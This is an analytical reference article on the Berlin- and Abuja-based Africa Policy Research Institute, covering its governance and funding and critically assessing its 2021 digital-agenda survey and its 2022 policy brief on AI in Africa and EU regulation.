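# The Africa Policy Research Institute and its work on AI governance

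## The institute, its founder and its funders

The Africa Policy Research Institute (APRI) is a non-profit think tank with offices in Berlin and Abuja, Nigeria. It publishes research on African economies, climate policy, minerals and foreign relations, and tries to get it to policymakers in Germany, the European Union and Africa. Olumide Abimbola, who trained as a social anthropologist, founded the institute and still runs it. APRI has done little work on artificial intelligence. The main piece is a May 2022 policy brief from a digital policy programme that APRI's website no longer lists.

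APRI opened to the public in mid-2021, but its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) dates its founding to 2021 in Abimbola's foreword and to early 2020 a page later. On Think Tanks, a directory of policy research organisations, gives 2021. APRI's accounts suggest that both dates could be right. The *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2022* (2024), the annual accounts for 2022, includes the balance sheet for the end of 2021, which already carries forward a loss of €1,431.79. The company had therefore probably existed formally for some months before it had any programme to announce.

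APRI was announced on 29 June 2021. In *Vorstellung von APRI*, Abimbola (2021) argued that Germany needed an independent, practical institute for research on Africa, rooted in both continents so that Africans and Europeans could each trust it as a place to meet. He thought existing policy debates had gone stale. At the end of that year, in a foreword to *Annual Report 2021*, compiled by Omondi (2021), he described APRI as the only Africa-focused think tank in Berlin. A later account of the founding adds the complaint that European policy towards Africa focused on security and migration and neglected most of what African governments deal with.

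Abimbola considered APRI, a Berlin company, an "African think tank" because of who would frame its questions. It would study Africa from an African perspective and give priority to African researchers and intellectuals, because a question that misdescribes the situation of African policymakers will produce recommendations that fail there. An institute with a German office and European donors can meet this definition. APRI's stated aims put its European audience first. It wanted to give Germany and the EU insight into policymaking on Africa, and "also" to offer policy options to Africans.

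The institute started with three programmes. Economy and Society was to study how African bureaucracies work, why policymakers make the choices they do, and how Germany and the EU could work with African governments without limiting those governments' options. Africa's Climate Agenda addressed how to balance climate action with industrialisation, growth and jobs. Africa's Digital Agenda was to produce research to help African governments speed up their digital transformation. The launch text listed e-commerce, digital taxation and the geopolitics of technology as topics for the digital programme, but not AI.

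APRI uses "digital agenda" to mean a country's aims and methods for using technology across its economy and government. The African Union (AU) has 55 African member states, and its Commission drafts continental strategies that do not bind them. A national AI strategy is a government document that sets priorities for developing, using and governing AI, usually without the force of law. Digital sovereignty is a state's or society's control over its own data, digital infrastructure and technology rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's data protection law, which also binds many organisations outside the EU that handle the data of people in the EU.

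### The founder, the company and the board

Abimbola studied communication in Ibadan and development studies in Uppsala, then earned his doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology in Halle. According to his APRI staff profile, *Olumide Abimbola*, he went on to work on trade and regional integration at the African Development Bank, where his projects included an index of how open African countries are to each other's travellers. His last post before APRI was at the CONNEX Support Unit, a G7 initiative. The German government and the European Commission funded the unit, and GIZ, Germany's agency for international development cooperation, hosted it.

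His background shows in APRI's later work on minerals and trade. The profile lists his fields as economic informality, trade policy, regional integration and natural resources. It does not list technology policy, and his closest connection to that field is a seat on the board of a University of California institute that studies money, technology and financial inclusion.

Two sources give different legal forms for APRI. Its entry in the Lobbyregister, Germany's register of organisations that seek to influence the parliament and federal government, gives the name as Africa Policy Research Private Institute gUG (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 24 July 2026). A UG is a limited company that can be founded with as little as one euro of capital but must save part of its profits, and the "g" marks it as non-profit for tax purposes. APRI's *Contact Us* page instead gives gGmbH, the non-profit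 version of the ordinary German limited company, which needs €25,000 of capital. APRI began with €500 and put €24,500 into a reserve in 2022, bringing the total to €25,000, so it was evidently planning to convert by then. Either the register entry is out of date or the conversion was still under way when the entry was made.

Under either form, the managing director holds the legal power. APRI's *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2023* (2025), its accounts for 2023, names Abimbola as the sole managing director, authorised to represent the company alone. The accounts mention shareholders but do not name them.

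APRI also has an advisory board, whose six members were the same in the reports for 2021, 2023 and 2024. Pierrette Herzberger-Fofana is listed as a member of the European Parliament for Germany. Cyril Obi directs Africa programmes at the Social Science Research Council in New York, and Nanjala Nyabola is a writer and political analyst. Baz Lecocq is a historian of Africa at the Humboldt University in Berlin, and Andrea Behrends is an anthropologist at Bayreuth. Ebrima Faal held senior posts at the African Development Bank and the International Monetary Fund. APRI credits the board with advice and strategic guidance, and mentions no power to approve budgets or dismiss the director. APRI sets out to inform EU policy, and Herzberger-Fofana was a sitting EU legislator. She also wrote the first contribution to APRI's Economy and Society programme in 2021, on the EU's strategy for the Sahel.

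APRI formally opened its Abuja office in 2024, and six of the institute's 25 staff are based there, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2024). Skoll Foundation's *Olumide Abimbola*, a short biography, describes both Abuja and Berlin as registered offices. For 2023, the annual report lists 20 staff members, while the accounts list an average of ten employees. The accounts also show €521,000 spent on bought-in services, nearly as much as the €551,000 spent on salaries and social insurance. Much of APRI's work thus seems to come from people who are not on its German payroll.

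### Who pays

APRI's founding funder remains unidentified. Abimbola thanked "funding partners" in the 2021 report without naming them, and the accounts do not break income down by donor. The sums were modest, and the company ended 2021 with total assets of about €133,000. APRI later reported that its funding had grown by 317% between 2021 and 2023. If that figure refers to revenue as defined in the accounts, its 2021 income was around €270,000.

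The institute's earliest grant with a public date came from the Ford Foundation, which gave $430,000 for work on climate, growth and jobs in Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal from May 2022 to December 2023 (*For knowledge generation to inform efforts to balance climate action*). The foundation then gave $700,000 for April 2024 to March 2027 (*Core support for Climate Action research and engagement with policymakers*).

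APRI's revenue was €1.10 million in 2022 and €1.12 million in 2023. It ended 2022 with a surplus of €521,000, which would be consistent with grants arriving before the work they paid for. In 2023 it spent about €100,000 more than it took in and covered the gap from its reserves. A Frankfurt law firm compiled both years' accounts from APRI's books and stated that it had not audited the underlying records. No newer accounts are public. In the July 2026 register entry, APRI attached the 2022 accounts under the heading for 2024.

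For 2025, however, the Lobbyregister entry gives something more useful than accounts, a list of donors with amounts in bands of €10,000.

| Funder | 2025, in thousand euros | Declared purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GIZ | 490–500 | APRI's own capacity, and its dialogue with German and European policymakers |
| GIZ | 220–230 | Linking research and economic policy in Africa; a project on colonial continuities in German development cooperation |
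| GIZ | 170–180 | Fourteen policy papers on the West African bloc ECOWAS |
| Ford Foundation | 400–410 | Climate policy research and dialogue in West Africa |
| Open Society Foundations | 320–330 | Green technology, youth employment, governance of raw materials |
| Stiftung Mercator | 210–220 | Geopolitics and geoeconomics in Africa-Europe relations |
| Robert Bosch Stiftung | 140–150 | Political dialogue |
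| European Climate Foundation | 120–130 | Climate dialogues and capacity |
| Mastercard Foundation | 90–100 | Green technology and youth employment |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | 60–70 | Green industrialisation |
| Global Good Collective x Amani | 10–20 | A climate finance fellowship |
| ClimateWorks Foundation | up to 10 | Climate policy research |

GIZ is by far the largest source, with between €880,000 and €910,000 across three grants. APRI declared €2.26 to €2.27 million in gifts but itemised only €1.35 to €1.44 million. The difference is almost exactly the size of the GIZ grants, so the likelier explanation is that APRI counted the public grants a second time under gifts. Unnamed donors could also account for it, since the register requires names only above a threshold, but it would be odd for APRI to name a donor of less than €10,000 and leave out more than €800,000. If APRI did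 count the grants twice, GIZ supplied about 40% of its donated and granted income in 2025. If the two totals are separate, the figure is about 28%. APRI also reported some income from economic activity but gave no amount.

Either share is well above what APRI declared for 2023. *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), APRI's first entry in the Lobbyregister, lists a single GIZ grant of €120,000 to €130,000 for Economy and Society, about 11% of that year's revenue. The entry is unreliable, though. It puts all gifts for 2023 at no more than €10,000, when a Ford Foundation grant was running for the entire year and revenue was above €1.1 million. It also counts 9.5 full-time posts as lobbying, close to the whole average workforce, while the entry for 2025 counts two.

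Other documents confirm several of the grants. APRI's *Geopolitics and Geoeconomics* page names Stiftung Mercator, a German private foundation, as the funder of the programme's first project, which produced a map of African mineral agreements. APRI credits GIZ with supporting the ECOWAS papers. The Mastercard Foundation's interest goes back at least to a 2023 survey of green technology across the continent. Canada's environment ministry, which is not on the 2025 list, supported a study of methane emissions from Nigerian oil and gas in 2024.

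It is too early to list the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance Fund as an APRI donor. In February 2026 APRI announced the launch in Nigeria of a two-year programme, under this fund, to help the country diversify its economy. The announcement gives no amount or terms, and it leaves open whether APRI receives money from the fund or only helps carry out the programme.

APRI also holds events with partners that are not among its declared donors for 2025. Brot für die Welt, a German Protestant aid agency, and Werkstatt Ökonomie co-hosted a session with APRI on reform of the World Trade Organization in March 2026, and the South African embassy co-hosted a webinar on raw materials that January. APRI's annual reports thank funders and partners together on one page, which makes the two easy to confuse, and Stiftung Mercator is both a funder and a partner.

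### The claim to independence

APRI calls itself independent and nonpartisan. It also takes German public money while advising on German and EU policy. Its largest single grant in 2025 came from a German government agency and paid for its capacity to take part in German and European debates.

How much this matters depends on the meaning of independence. If it means belonging to no party, ministry or university, On Think Tanks supports the claim, since it lists APRI as a non-profit without institutional affiliation. If it means taking no instructions from clients, APRI has declared in the register that it lobbies solely in its own interest and holds no commissions. That declaration and the published list of donors are the safeguards APRI offers. Neither its description of itself nor its register entry specifies which money it would refuse, or whether a funder may see or change a draft before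 publication. APRI cites no code of conduct of its own in the entry. Written rules of this kind would be useful because APRI has one managing director and a board that only advises.

APRI's lobbying is some evidence against simple capture by its funders. The institute declared one specific aim in 2026, which was for Germany, and through it the EU, to free its Africa policy from the stigma of "development policy" and treat it as ordinary foreign policy in Germany's own interest. This is an awkward message for a development agency to finance. The project on colonial continuities is more awkward still, because it criticises German development cooperation itself. A sceptic could reply that agencies often fund criticism they can tolerate. Nothing in the accounts or the register suggests that a funder altered an APRI publication, but such documents would be unlikely to show it. They do show that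 APRI is financially exposed, since losing GIZ's support would remove between a quarter and two fifths of its income.

Funding can affect an institute's choice of subjects as well as its conclusions. APRI described every foundation gift in 2025 as project funding, and neither these gifts nor the GIZ grants had a stated purpose of digital policy or AI. It is not known whether APRI sought such funding and failed to get it, or had already lost interest. The 2025 list is a poor guide to the funding of the May 2022 AI brief. The only grant publicly dated to that spring came from the Ford Foundation and was for climate and jobs.

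## 2021: a survey of African digital policies and a critique of Europe's offer

The feed for APRI's *Africa's Digital Agenda* category lists six items. Five appeared between 18 August and 23 November 2021, and the sixth is the AI brief of May 2022. Abimbola, Ndzendze and Aggad (2021) published the most ambitious of the five, *What is Africa's Digital Agenda?*, in September. They asked what common programme emerges from African governments' digital plans and how Europe's involvement affects it.

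Bhaso Ndzendze headed a department at the University of Johannesburg and was a visiting fellow at APRI. The author notes disclose that Faten Aggad was advising the AU's High Representative on relations with the EU. She therefore knew the negotiations from inside, but she also worked for one side in them.

### Where governments put their digital plans

Abimbola and colleagues sorted countries by the kind of document that set out their digital agenda. Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Senegal had dedicated strategies. Senegal's ran to 2025 and covered cheaper and faster internet, online government, support for start-ups, and technology for sectors such as farming, fishing and health. One target was for 40% of administrative procedures, such as birth registrations and tax declarations, to take place online by 2025.

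The Gambia, Namibia and Gabon had no such strategy but wrote digital aims into their national development plans. The Gambian plan for 2018 to 2021 aimed to raise the share of people who go online daily from 20% to 90%, but the share was 23.7% in January 2021. Ghana and Zambia, the last group, had digital aims scattered across separate policies and initiatives. Ghana had a financial inclusion strategy, a policy on digital financial services, a roadmap for digital payments and a cybersecurity policy.

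These categories are less clear-cut than they look. Ghana had adopted a national policy on information and communication technology in 2003, and it is unclear why this does not count as a dedicated strategy, unless it is too old. The categories are also a poor guide to delivery. In the UN's 2020 e-government index, which Abimbola and colleagues reproduce in part, Ghana scored 0.596 and Namibia 0.575, ahead of Egypt at 0.553 and Kenya at 0.533. Despite its detailed strategy, Senegal is not among the fourteen top-ranked African countries in their table.

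The brief presents five priorities as the outline of an African digital agenda:

- Infrastructure comes first. More than 30 governments had procured 3G networks, and more than 20 had built fibre-optic networks and e-government platforms.
- E-government appears in virtually every plan the authors reviewed.
- Cybersecurity appears in almost every plan too, but most countries had yet to turn it into a national strategy or a data protection law.
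- E-commerce was growing, held back by a lack of trust, bank accounts and street addresses.
- Digital taxation was spreading, with Kenya, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zimbabwe already taxing digital services in some form.

The last of these priorities, taxation, does not really come from the survey, since the brief itself describes it as "not prominent" in national digital plans. Digital skills feature in all four of the dedicated strategies and in the brief's own summary, but do not get a heading among the priorities. The list thus reflects what governments had written down, but also the authors' judgement of what mattered in 2021 and the programme's declared interest in digital taxation.

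AI is a minor theme in the paper. It mentions that Mauritius planned an AI council and chatbots for government websites, and notes in passing that Africans help to train AI algorithms, "albeit not always consensually".

### Can a reader check the survey?

Abimbola and colleagues call their review "the most comprehensive of its kind". They discuss nine of the AU's 55 member states in any detail. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, appear only in examples. The review refers to "selected African countries" without explaining how they were selected, and it does not link to a dataset. Its source list includes official documents from eleven African states.

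They may well have read more than they cited, since three research assistants worked on the brief. But readers can't tell which documents they looked at, how they decided what counted as a digital agenda, or which countries make up the "handful" that had none. The nine country sketches are useful as descriptions of published plans. The claims about the whole continent need more support, and at least one of them, that Egypt was the only African country with a national AI strategy, was wrong.

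The brief also makes the doubtful claim that only South Africa had a comprehensive legal framework comparable to the EU's. Kenya had passed a Data Protection Act in 2019, which the brief leaves out of its account of the country. Teevan and Domingo (2022), in *The Global Gateway and the EU as a digital actor in Africa*, report that 27 African countries, about half the continent, had data protection and privacy laws. Both statements could be true, since a country can have such a law without it being comparable to the GDPR, but Abimbola and colleagues do not explain what they were comparing.

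### How EU rules reach Africa

The argument about Europe starts from the EU's view of data as a key economic and political resource. The EU regulates data at home, above all through the GDPR, and in 2020 and 2021 it proposed further laws on digital markets, online services and AI. It also wants others to adopt its approach. Abimbola and colleagues quote a strategy in which the European Commission promises to project the European model abroad and names Africa among its partners.

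China had built much of Africa's digital infrastructure, with Huawei responsible for up to 70% of 4G base stations. According to the brief, Europe's leverage came from its position as the continent's largest donor, giving about €20 billion a year in aid, and from its treaties. A treaty can bring European definitions into the law of the countries that sign it. Those countries must then pass and enforce matching legislation, possibly before they have agreed among themselves on the e-commerce rules of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA). Joint EU-AU programmes have much less legal force, but the authors think they also pull African policy towards European models.

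Abimbola and colleagues' main example is Article 15 of the agreement that the EU had just negotiated with the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states. They trace the text of the article, which covers the processing of personal data, to the preamble of the GDPR. They conclude that the EU has in effect legally obliged the group's African members to comply with the regulation.

That goes further than the evidence allows. A treaty can borrow principles and definitions from the GDPR without adopting its detailed duties or penalties, and the preamble of an EU regulation explains the rules but does not set them. The paper does not compare the two texts, so it is hard to tell how much the negotiators copied. It also relies on the version that the chief negotiators had initialled in April 2021, which was not yet binding. Still, a government that accepts data protection principles in a treaty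 will need domestic law to match, and many African governments had none.

Teevan and Domingo offer a rival explanation for the spread of European rules, arguing that the GDPR has travelled mainly through markets. Companies that want to keep their European customers apply it to all their operations, then press governments elsewhere to adopt similar rules because one set is easier to follow than several. If this is right, an African government could strike Article 15 from the treaty and still face much of the same pressure. Abimbola and Aggad, who co-wrote the brief, gave a version of this explanation two months later in their introduction to a collection of essays, *Towards a Policy fit for Purpose Between Africa and Europe* (2021). They wrote that any company seeking access to the EU's market must follow its rules. The GDPR had also, they wrote, inspired similar laws in Brazil, Australia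 and California, which did not need European aid to be persuaded.

The funding described in the brief is also a weak illustration of leverage. Abimbola and colleagues report that the EU had earmarked €82.5 million for six projects involving digital and space technology. Nearly 39% of this was for the AfCFTA and 30% for monitoring food security and ecosystems from space. Digitalisation as such was allotted 9.6%, or about €8 million, for the Africa-Europe Digital for Development Hub, which is meant to share knowledge between the two continents. The whole package is about 0.4% of one year's European aid to Africa, based on the brief's aid figure. A government seems unlikely to rewrite its data laws for a share of the package, though it might do so to protect its wider relationship with the EU.

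The brief's description of the hub as a unilateral European tool that African countries had not approved is better supported. A year later, Teevan and Domingo found that the hub had focused on dialogue among Europeans and had been "rather slow" to engage partners elsewhere, including in Africa.

As an alternative, Abimbola and colleagues propose building a digital agenda from the bottom up, on three levels. At the domestic level, businesses and civil society would help write national agendas, a process the researchers found too government-led almost everywhere except Senegal. Governments would then harmonise these agendas across the continent. At the international level, foreign states and multinational companies would work within the resulting framework. The researchers expect benefits including a larger market for investors, a common position on digital tax, and a human rights standard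 for holding both governments and foreign companies to account. They also expect African standards to drift further apart if each country borrows from a different patron, whether China, the EU, the US or Russia.

That last argument is good, and it applies even to a country that is happy with its foreign model. But agreement at the continental level is difficult. African states adopted the Malabo Convention, which covers cybersecurity and data protection, in 2014, and by late 2021 only eight had ratified it. The brief does not explain why governments that had left one common standard unratified for seven years would agree on a broader one.

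### Data extractivism and the case for investment

A month before the brief, Joshua Kwesi Aikins (2021) had described the problem as one of power in his essay *Sucht zuerst das digitale Königreich?*. The essay is in English, but its German title adapts the advice of Ghana's independence leader Kwame Nkrumah to seek first the political kingdom. Aikins is concerned with data extractivism, in which companies gather data in less regulated countries on a scale that Western rules would prohibit, and keep the data and the revenue. He contrasts this with digital self-determination, which he thinks requires African states and peoples to have real influence over how technology develops and whom it benefits, not just formal sovereignty.

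Aikins's main case is Zipline, a US company that delivers medicines by drone to rural health stations in Ghana. Admirers treat the service as an example of "leapfrogging", or skipping stages of development that richer countries went through. Aikins points out that under a four-year contract from 2019, Ghana would pay the company at least $12.5 million in public money, none of which would build public infrastructure. The operating data, the lessons learned and the improved piloting algorithms are outside Ghanaian control.

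The loss of data and know-how is more telling than the payment to a foreign company, which is normal when a country imports a service. But Aikins does not estimate what the data are worth or discuss whether Ghana could have bargained for a share of them, and one contract cannot establish a pattern for a continent. He proposes putting such data in public hands or under strict public control, yet he also describes growing interference with the internet around elections and protests. A government that interferes in this way may not be a safe keeper of its citizens' data.

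*Europe's Digital Strategy in Africa* (Iyer, 2021) makes a different criticism, that Europe was offering rules when Africa needed capital. Neema Iyer founded Pollicy, a civic technology organisation in Kampala, and had reviewed a draft of the September brief. She notes that European investors held €239 billion of direct investment in Africa in 2018, only 2.7% of their total abroad, and that China, the US and the UK captured 70% of cross-border e-commerce trade with the continent. These figures are consistent with her claim but don't prove it, because the first covers investment in every sector, not just technology, and the second covers trade.

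Iyer compares mobile money in two countries to show the harm bad regulation can do. In Kenya, 72% of people had a mobile money account. In Nigeria, where the central bank restricted services led by telecoms companies, 3% did. Regulation is a plausible cause of the gap, although the two countries differ in many other ways. The comparison supports a general warning against heavy regulation. It provides little evidence about European data protection rules or policy transfer, the adoption by one jurisdiction of rules designed in another, because the restrictions were Nigerian and concerned who may run a payment service.

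Her other objections do bear on policy transfer. The AU works mostly through non-binding "soft law", so rules that suit the EU's institutions may go unenforced. Authoritarian governments can also turn regulation against their citizens through social media taxes, hate speech bills and censorship. The second objection is also a problem for APRI's other authors, because governments can use home-grown rules in the same way.

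Aikins and Iyer agree that Africans should write their own digital rules, but Iyer wants more European private investment and closer links to the EU's single market, while Aikins sees foreign private ownership as a large part of the problem. Attaching conditions on data and skills to foreign investment could reconcile the two positions, but neither Aikins nor Iyer develops this idea.

APRI therefore has no single doctrine of digital sovereignty. The November collection carries a notice that APRI takes no institutional positions on public policy. Its contributors agree that Africans should control the rules and benefit from the technology, but differ on how much control of data and infrastructure this requires. The September brief mentions Senegal, whose president ordered in June 2021 that all government data be moved to national data centres in the name of digital sovereignty. Its text does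 not mention that Huawei built the national data centre, as Teevan and Domingo report. Senegal had gained control over where its data were stored but relied on a Chinese company for the building and equipment. Teevan and Domingo found no common African understanding of digital sovereignty, which some use to mean technological autonomy and others to mean storing data at home.

The two tax articles are more technical. In APRI's *Was bedeutet der G7-Vorschlag zur Digitalbesteuerung für Afrika?*, Mustapha Ndajiwo and Learnmore Nyamudzanga examined a US-led plan to let countries tax multinationals that have no physical presence there. It would cover only about 100 very large companies, and African governments would have to drop their own digital taxes in return, so some might lose revenue. Ruth Wamuyu, in the November collection, was more hopeful. She thought the EU and Africa had a shared interest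 in taxing such companies, and that Europe could help African states remove tax breaks protected by investment treaties. The global deal has since faltered. Reuters (2025) reported that the US had withdrawn from the process and that several countries were keeping or considering national digital taxes.

### Who cited the brief

Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, cited the September brief in December 2021. Teevan and Domingo cited it in November 2022 in a paper for the European Centre for Development Policy Management (ECDPM) on Global Gateway, the EU's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. They used it as a source on the Ghanaian government's plans to expand the digital economy and speed up digital services, but did not cite it for APRI's own contribution, the treaty argument and the three-level proposal. Their list of think tanks shaping the African digital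 debate includes Iyer's Pollicy but not APRI.

Their paper does reach some similar conclusions, for instance that the EU should start from its partners' needs and stop tying investment to the adoption of European standards. But these could easily have come from the more than 20 interviews and conversations they had held with European and African policymakers. Neither citation is evidence that any government or EU institution changed its policy because of APRI's work.

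## 2022: the policy brief on artificial intelligence in Africa

APRI published its main work on AI, Policy Brief No. 8, *AI in Africa*, on 30 May 2022. Its outside author, Rachel Adams, was principal researcher at Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, and led an observatory on responsible AI. Adams (2022) asks what part the continent plays in producing AI, what harm AI does there, and how far European rules would help.

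### What the brief counts as AI

Adams defines AI by its whole life cycle, from the raw materials and labour needed to build infrastructure and datasets, through design and development, to the use and review of finished systems. Those systems include machine learning and "broader data-driven systems", such as digital identity schemes. By this definition, Africa is already deeply involved in AI as a supplier of resources and cheap labour, though most of the profit goes elsewhere. A definition limited to trained models would make the continent look mainly like a customer.

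The brief defines AI so broadly that almost any large database can count. It rarely separates the harm done by a learning system from the harm an ordinary computer system would also have done. It also doesn't fully follow its own definition, since mining isn't among its six areas of concern.

The first area is digital identity. In Namibia, the telecoms company MTC was introducing an AI-driven identity check that would store customers' faces or fingerprints, and it had published little about who could see this data. The second is facial recognition, which foreign developers often build without training it on African faces. Adams cites Vumacam, which was setting up a camera network in South Africa with Danish software to pick out suspicious behaviour. She also cites Uganda, where Huawei's technology helped the authorities find and arrest supporters of the opposition leader Bobi Wine. Vumacam's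 cameras might flag the wrong person, but the harm in Uganda came from identifying people correctly, so better training data would make it worse.

Adams argues that social media platforms have too few moderators who know African languages and politics. She cites Nigeria, whose government banned Twitter after the platform removed a post by the president. (She dates the ban to 2020, but it began in June 2021.) Click workers label images, audio or video to train AI, for a tiny payment per item. Residents of Dadaab, a refugee camp in Kenya, do this work in tents full of computers. Gig workers for apps such as Uber have little job security, and software monitors them constantly.

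The last area is foreign influence. By May 2021, 40 of 54 African countries had signed agreements under China's Belt and Road Initiative, which brought surveillance cameras, 5G networks and cloud computing to many cities. In Cape Town, Amazon was building on land that Dutch colonisers had taken from the Khoi and the San, with a promise of 8,000 direct jobs.

Adams relies largely on news reports for these cases. The reports are good evidence that each kind of harm occurs, but not of how common it is.

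### South Africa's social grants

The most detailed case concerns the grants that about 18 million South Africans receive from the state. In 2012 the country's social security agency hired Cash Paymaster Services to pay out the grants through a digital identity system. This gave the contractor's parent company, Net1, access to the recipients' data, which it used to target them with loans and other financial products. Because its subsidiary paid out the grants, Net1 could deduct the repayments before the money reached the borrower. The deductions left some people with little or nothing at the end of the month.

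The data helped Net1 find customers, and control of the payments removed much of the risk of lending to people with very little money. Neither step needed AI. Adams writes that the system was "later to encompass more advanced AI analytics", but does not say what the analytics did or whether they made things worse. The case is therefore stronger evidence for rules on data use and public contracts than for rules on AI. A ban on lending by any company in the contractor's group would have stopped the practice regardless of the technology used.

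Adams concludes that the companies shared data unethically and that South Africans knew too little about their digital rights. The second lesson seems weaker, because a well-informed recipient would still have faced one corporate group that controlled both the grant and the loan. Her broader remedy, strong data protection law with an effective oversight body, fits the case better.

### Four policy documents and the count since

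Adams reviews three national documents and a continental model from Smart Africa, an organisation that African heads of state set up in 2013 to promote digital development.

| Document | Status in May 2022 | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | Published in 2018 as a working group's report | Uses of AI in manufacturing, health care, finance, farming, ports and energy; skills, research funding and an ethics committee |
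| Egypt | Published in July 2021, to run for three to five years | AI in government and for development; skills; a leading role in international cooperation |
| Rwanda | Draft, expected in 2022 | Six priority areas, grouped as enablers, accelerators and safeguards |
| Smart Africa blueprint | Published in 2021 with the South African government | Skills, bringing research to market, infrastructure, networks and regulation |

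Mauritius started from industries that might use AI, and Egypt from its national development goals. Adams prefers the Egyptian approach, though she doubts that Egypt's strategy will deal with mass surveillance and government censorship. She thinks the documents could do much to protect personal data and reduce dependence on foreign technology. But they pay too little attention to click workers and gig workers, and don't go far enough on disinformation, facial recognition or environmental damage. Some of these gaps are unsurprising, since a government that monitors its opponents has little reason to restrict surveillance.

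The brief contradicts itself on Rwanda. Its summary and introduction list Rwanda among the countries that had published a strategy, but the body describes a policy that the government was still finalising. The brief does correct the mistake about Egypt made by Abimbola and colleagues, who had overlooked the strategy that Mauritius published three years before their survey.

The number has since grown. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists 17 countries that had adopted a strategy by April 2026, just under a third of the AU's members, if Zimbabwe, which is entered twice, is counted once. Lesotho is listed both as having adopted a strategy and as still developing one, so a strict count might be 16. *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (Munga and Quansah, 2025) had earlier found twelve strategies and three policies. Its count includes Namibia, which is not on the OECD's list.

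Sources also disagree about the date of Algeria's strategy. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) gives 2021, and the OECD gives 2024. If the earlier date is right, Adams missed a strategy too.

Gabon may soon join the list. Its government was close to finishing a strategy for 2026 to 2030, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*. South Africa, however, which had helped publish the continental blueprint in 2021, withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*. That November, the officials redrafting the policy told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief its members (Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*).

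### The case against copying European rules

Adams thinks African governments can learn from the EU's emphasis on fundamental rights and democracy. But she doubts that European rules will fit countries where data, reliable electricity and computing power are scarce. The European rules were written for places that already have these resources, so they don't help other countries acquire them.

Her main example is the EU AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. She argues that rights-based laws like this tend to protect individual rights such as privacy and free expression but neglect the socio-economic rights that matter most for inequality. She also thinks sorting systems by risk may miss slower harms to society, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge, poor conditions in click work and the gig economy, and environmental damage.

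This criticism is only partly right. The Act's high-risk list includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, so it covers some decisions that socio-economic rights depend on. Software that allocates work to drivers could fall under employment. Click work is a better example of a gap. Much of it happens before there is a finished system to classify, and the Act regulates the system, not the pay or conditions of the people who labelled its training data. The brief's broad definition of AI is useful here because it takes those workers into account.

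Adams describes the Act itself less reliably. She writes that high-risk technologies, "such as live biometrics", are banned in many circumstances. In the adopted text, banned and high-risk uses are separate categories. Article 5 covers prohibited practices and Annex III contains the main list of high-risk systems, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A high-risk system is legal if the companies and public bodies responsible for it meet the Act's requirements.

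This mistake is easy to make with biometrics, because Article 5 bars the police from most uses of live facial recognition in public, while Annex III treats other remote biometric identification as high-risk. But the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already separated banned uses from high-risk ones, so later amendments don't explain the error. An African official who relied on the brief could conclude that copying the Act meant banning high-risk AI. Adams also expected independent audits of riskier systems, whereas the adopted Act lets the providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance.

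The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and later delayed part of it. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys now start on 2 August 2028. The amendment also bans AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. An African government that copied the high-risk rules today would impose duties that companies in Europe do not yet have to meet.

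The amendment did not delay the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Adams does not discuss these models in her brief, which came out six months before ChatGPT. They raise a question about her central recommendation that African countries build up local AI. Egypt has developed an Arabic language model called Karnak, and Nigeria a model called Atlas that covers its three main languages and Nigerian-accented English. But the OECD judges that most African countries can't rely solely on building models or on buying foreign ones. It recommends combining local data with targeted model development, and notes that much of the value comes from applications. A government could follow Adams's advice this way without trying to train a frontier model.

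### The GDPR and Global Gateway

Adams argues that small African firms may be unable to afford the technical security the GDPR requires, which would shut them out of international markets. Adams also objects that the GDPR creates two levels of protection, because a company in Africa must guard Europeans' data more carefully than Africans' data.

Both are plausible, but Adams gives no figures for costs or for firms that have lost business. She also overstates the GDPR's reach, writing that any African organisation that processes Europeans' data must comply, wherever the processing takes place. Under Article 3, the regulation generally applies to a firm with no base in the EU only if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. A clinic in Nairobi does not become subject to it by treating a German tourist. Adams contrasts the GDPR with Kenya's data protection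 law, which she thinks covers only processing inside Kenya. But under Section 4, that law also applies to organisations abroad that process the data of people in Kenya.

The two complaints also call for opposite remedies. If African governments raised their standards to the GDPR's level, Africans would have the same protection as Europeans, but every local start-up would have to pay for compliance, even those with no European customers. Keeping standards low would save the start-ups money but leave the gap in protection. Adams does not choose between these remedies. Public help with small firms' security costs might ease the conflict, but many regulators lack the money for it.

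She is much more positive about Global Gateway, under which the EU had announced €150 billion for Africa a few months earlier. She calls it a "critical step" and wants African governments to use it to widen access to fibre-optic cables, cloud services and data centres. Although she is wary of foreign infrastructure elsewhere in the brief, she does not discuss who would own these assets or on what terms.

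By 2026, analysts at the EU's own security studies institute were more cautious. In *Africa's Digital Edge*, Bômont and Marangio (2026) concede that the EU cannot match the scale of Chinese financing or American digital platforms. They suggest that the EU offer African countries a way to diversify their suppliers, and warn that its projects must be affordable and come with local skills and maintenance. Only 36% of Africans had internet access in 2025, so the need that Adams described remains large.

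### What Adams recommends

Adams ends the brief with proposals under six headings. On infrastructure, she recommends that governments extend internet access, prevent shutdowns and make more data available for development. On regional cooperation, she proposes common rules for foreign technology companies, possibly including taxes on social media platforms, and agreements to share public data across borders. She suggests using the e-commerce protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area for the data agreements. On skills, she wants training for policymakers as well as workers, more women in technical and decision-making posts, and easier entry for Africans with data science skills.

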